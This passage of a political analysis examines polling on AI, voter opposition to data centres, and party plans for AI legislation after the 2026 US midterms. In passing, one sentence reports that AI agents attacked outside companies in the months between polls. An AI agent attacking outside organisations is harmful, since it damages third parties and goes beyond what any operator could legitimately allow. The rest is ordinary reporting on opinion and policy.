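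When pollsters ask about AI directly, Americans express distrust and want rules. Gallup found in September 2025 that 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep government rules on AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Of these polls, this one comes closest to testing support for accelerationism. But its wording makes it easy to choose rules, since it doesn't say how much slower AI would develop or what people would give up. Someone who would accept only a month's delay could agree with it.

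Voters were still hostile a year later. In the NBC News exit poll, two-thirds said that AI will do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23 per cent in the same poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Other news reports describe the question as covering both AI and data centres. If so, a voter angry about a building site and a voter afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

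Polls that make people choose between issues give a very different impression. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked their first and second most important issues from a list of 16.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% said they do |
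| Puck, June 2026 | Most important issue, from a list | AI: 1% first, 4% first or second. Cost of living: 46% first or second |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI will do society more harm or good | Two-thirds said harm |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Importance of data centres to the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | A new data centre in the voter's community | 76% opposed |

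The low ranking and the high share of voters calling the issue "major" can both be true, since a voter can call several issues major but choose only two as top issues. The polls were also five months apart, and in that time AI agents attacked outside companies and the heads of AI laboratories asked for a slowdown. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39.

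AI did not decide the election. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, surveyed 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator, a progressive polling project, and found that the cost of living motivated them most. Health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered. Exit polls analysed by CBS News showed a referendum on Trump, with voters blaming him for a bad economy. An opposition party that had never mentioned AI would probably still have gained many seats.

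### Data centres and fear of AI

Opposition to data centres was the most visible part of the public's hostility. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures against them, including a complete ban on construction in Ohio. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned for strict limits. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", then stopped issuing new permits as opposition grew. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters the pause was "in name only".

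Most people who oppose data centres give reasons unrelated to dangerous AI models. Researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2026, asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words, and reported the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, often water, and 15 per cent mentioned noise or other effects on daily life. Thirteen per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and 10 per cent mentioned utility bills. Electricity prices were a less common complaint than politicians' speeches implied, although some people who mentioned the environment may also have been worried about bills.

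The two kinds of worry overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also oppose having a data centre nearby, while those who expect it to help are more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centres represent the fear of losing one's job to AI as well as rising energy prices. Some politicians also linked them with catastrophe. Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator, said in his victory speech that technology tycoons build bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction".

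A company could satisfy many opponents of data centres by generating its own electricity, recycling its water and building away from houses, without testing a single model, and a law requiring safety tests would not help someone whose electricity bill had gone up. Accelerationists can therefore fairly say that the ballot measures were not a vote for safety-centred policy. But if enough states follow Ohio, the measures may slow AI more than any safety law Congress has considered, because developers need the computers in those data centres. The measures would not require anyone to use the extra time to make models safer.

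The argument about beating China failed to persuade voters in the campaign. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Politico that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where her party most needed it. Trump had made the race with China the centre of his case for data centres. He had also told Americans to refuse them if they wanted to live in "squalor", which is unlikely to have helped. Whether or not the argument was right, the survey on data centres shows why it failed. The drawbacks were local, while the benefit of beating China was distant and shared with everybody.

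### What each side plans for 2027

Democrats have promised investigations first. According to Lau and colleagues, incoming committee leaders want to examine AI companies, data centres, the industry's links to the White House, and chip sales to China. Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need to "plant new forests" to print the subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, said the majority must prioritise protecting Americans from "AI billionaires". Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who won a close primary with $1.6 million in help from Public First, promises rules for chatbots and federal transparency standards.

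It is less clear who would write a law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their work. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both houses. Lori Trahan may move ahead with her stricter version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which hopes to draft bills.

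Leading the Future ends the campaign with just over $20 million. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Conway has started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. But the network has not said it will pull back. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that anyone serious about it should build a broad coalition.

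By Hunt's arithmetic, Leading the Future and its allies can easily stop a bill, because they need to keep only 41 of the 44 Republican senators. But the group wants a law that overrides state rules, which would need at least 16 Democratic senators and the approval of a Democratic House. If Congress passes nothing, the existing state laws remain in force. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November, and those governments can add laws of their own.
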